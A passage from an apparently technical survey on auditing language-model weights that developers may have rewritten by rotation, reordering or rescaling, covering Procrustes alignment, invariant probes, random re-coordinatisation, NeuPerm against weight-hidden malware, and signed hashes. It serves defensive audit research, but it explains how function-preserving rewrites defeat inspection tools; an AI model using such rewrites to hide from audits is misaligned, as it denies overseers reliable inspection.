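where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on R, so we need the largest possible trace. Let UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of EᵀE′. The trace then equals Tr(ΣZ), where Z = VᵀRᵀU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives

R = UVᵀ

For example, let E = [2 0; 0 1] hold the embeddings of two tokens. A quarter turn changes it to E′ = [0 2; −1 0]. Then

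EᵀE′ = [0 4; −1 0] = I · [4 0; 0 1] · [0 1; −1 0]

Leaving out the singular values 4 and 1 gives R = [0 1; −1 0], which is the quarter turn.

If someone also fine-tuned the model, so that E′ = [0.1 2.1; −0.9 0], the same formula gives a turn of 87.8 degrees instead of 90. The two embeddings differ by 3.14 before alignment (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and by 0.15 after it. The fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.17, so the fitted rotation removed a small part of the real change. An aligned difference can therefore understate what fine-tuning did.

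Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, apply this method to language models. They compute R from the embeddings and use the Hungarian algorithm to check whether it is close to a reordering. In one test, they added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama-3.2-3B. The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent, close to guessing, but the alignment score stayed at 99.2 percent of its maximum.

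The method even worked after a small Qwen model was given a different vocabulary and new embeddings trained from scratch. After 4.8 billion tokens of training, the embeddings of words in both vocabularies were enough to match all 896 coordinates correctly. This worked because the other layers kept their old coordinates, so the new embeddings had to fit them.

Zhang and Goldstein report a perfect score on a benchmark of related and unrelated models. None of those models has changed coordinates inside its attention heads, so the score is weak evidence about deliberate rewrites. Their significance test is also designed to detect a reordering. For a general rotation, an inspector should check how much difference remains after alignment, which is close to zero for an exact copy. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet identify every combination of changes.

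### Why one layer is easy and all layers together are hard

Each step so far has an efficient solution because everything else is already known. Matching the neurons of one MLP is an assignment problem if we know the rotation R, and finding R is a Procrustes problem if we know the order of the neurons. When we know neither, the best choice of each depends on the other. In an ordinary multilayer network, the orders of neighboring layers depend on each other in the same way. The joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

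For an exact copy of a transformer, this difficulty mostly disappears. The inspector can find R from the embedding alone, because the embedding has no neurons to reorder, and can then match heads and neurons layer by layer. The problem is harder when the models differ in other ways, because no choice of R and matching makes all the weights agree, and an error in one part affects the others.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) studies the hardest version of the problem, in which the two models come from separate training runs. It finds a rotation by Procrustes and matches heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which basis changes inside the heads don't affect. It matches neurons by solving one assignment problem at a time while holding the rest fixed, which is fast but can miss the best solution.

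To judge an alignment, they average the weights of the two models in varying proportions and measure how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two originals. Alignment reduced the rise from 1.69 to 0.36 for small image transformers and from 4.35 to 1.57 for small versions of GPT-2. A slower method, which adjusts the alignment by training on data, reduced it further, to 0.00 for the image transformers and 0.41 for the GPT-2 models. This training mainly refined the rotation and left the matches between heads and neurons essentially unchanged.

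A low value means the averaged model works well, which is weaker than showing that both models compute the same function. For an audit, alignment is therefore most reliable between a model and its own descendants. Alignment also requires an authentic reference, as the previous section explains.

### Training the tool on rewritten copies

A developer who can't remove a tool's dependence on coordinates can try to train the tool to ignore them, by rewriting each example network at random during training and keeping its label. In the earlier tests on image networks, this helped weight readers a great deal with shapes but only partly with digits and photographs.

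The protection covers only the kinds of changes in the training set, and perhaps only within the range seen there. Training a reader on reordered copies does not teach it to ignore rescaling. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of augmentation, which creates new training examples by averaging the weights of two aligned models. This adds variety, but the averaged network computes a new function, so training on it does not teach a reader which differences to ignore.

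This method fails completely against arbitrary rotations when a probe reads a single activation from the residual stream. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so a probe that gives the same answer after every rotation can use only the vector's length, which rarely indicates the property of interest. A tool needs several activations, or weights together with activations, to find anything else that rotations preserve. Bakker and Louizos built probes that meet this condition by design, because they use angles relative to anchor inputs.

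### Applying a random change before use

An inspector can also apply a function-preserving change to a model when it arrives. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) does this to disable malware hidden in the weights of downloaded models. The malware is stored in pieces in the digits of particular weights, so whoever extracts it must know where those weights are. NeuPerm randomly shuffles neurons and attention heads, which puts the pieces out of order without changing the model's function.

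The shuffle moved about 60 percent of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, and the model's average score on a reading test went from 18.09 to 18.01. A score this low is not a very sensitive measure of damage, and comparing logits would have been more direct, but the algebra also implies that the model's outputs should not change apart from rounding.

Gilkarov and Dubin tested the defense against MaleficNet, which hides malware in a model's weights and uses error correction so that the malware survives small changes to them. MaleficNet's developers had shown that extraction fails if the ratio of signal to noise falls below 1. For nine malware samples in the language model, the ratio was between 6.9 and 7.8 before the shuffle and between −0.9 and −2.1 after it. Random noise too small to hurt the model's performance did not change the ratio. In image models, the shuffle had to change at least 40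 percent of the parameters to work reliably, and it can't affect anything stored in weights that it doesn't move.

An inspector can make an audit independent of coordinates by applying a uniformly random rotation to the model before running the tool. If the developer has already rotated the model by some R, the combined rotation is still uniformly random, whatever R was. The tool's possible results therefore have the same probabilities whichever rotation the developer chose.

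Randomizing the coordinates makes the results consistent but not necessarily useful, because a frozen probe would almost always output noise. It suits methods that the inspector fits afresh, such as a sparse autoencoder trained with Adam. Repeating the fit in several random coordinate systems shows which findings recur, but requires several training runs. The same argument holds for reordering but not for rescaling, because no uniform distribution exists over all positive factors. For rescaling, the inspector should normalize the scales first.

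A random rewrite leaves harmful behavior in place because the function stays the same. It also breaks any tool calibrated on the old coordinates, so the rewrite has to come before calibration.

### Keeping custody of the weights

The remaining option is to detect any change to the weights. At calibration, the inspector computes a cryptographic hash of the weight file, signs it, and stores it with the tool and its threshold. Before each use, the inspector recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

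Hashing a large model is quick. Gilkarov and Dubin give the size of a model with 70 billion parameters as about 140 gigabytes, which takes a little over two minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second. Li and colleagues describe how owners of watermarked models can register signed evidence with a judge or on a distributed ledger, which also proves when the evidence existed. An inspector could register the hash of an audited model in the same way.

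A matching hash does not show whether the weights were changed before calibration, and the inspector still has to confirm that the deployed system loads the hashed file. If a legitimate update is a known conversion, such as rotation before quantization, the developer can record the rotation matrix with the new hash. The inspector can then use the matrix to adapt the old tools to the new coordinates instead of refitting them, and can check the record by repeating the developer's conversion.

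### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Transformations covered | Requirements | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the tool | Any invertible change at the reading point, if the training recipe allows for it | Labeled examples run through the inspected model | Labels about the model's own behavior can be scarce or expensive |
| Measure invariants | Depends on the quantity; singular values of W_V W_O survive basis changes inside heads and rotation | Knowledge of the architecture; folded gains | Different functions can share the same values, and few invariants predict properties relevant to safety |
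| Compute a canonical form | Each type of change for which there is a rule | All weights and full knowledge of the architecture | Ties, and large jumps after small real changes |
| Align weights to a reference | Reordering, rescaling, rotation and basis changes inside heads | An authentic reference with matching architecture | Alignment can absorb part of a real change and is less reliable between separately trained models |
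| Align activations to a reference | Reordering, rescaling or rotation at the reading point | Stored activations from the reference on inputs that can be run again | Fine-tuning makes the estimate inexact |
| Train on rewritten copies | The types and sizes of change used in training | Many example networks and extra training | Protection is often partial, and a probe on single activations cannot learn to ignore all rotations |
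| Apply a random change first | Reordering and rotation; rescaling only after normalization | Permission to rewrite the weights, and tools fitted afterward | Harmful behavior remains, and results need averaging over several runs |
| Keep custody with signed hashes | Every change to the file after calibration | A hash from the time of calibration, and control over which file the system loads | Earlier changes stay hidden, and every legitimate update needs a new record |
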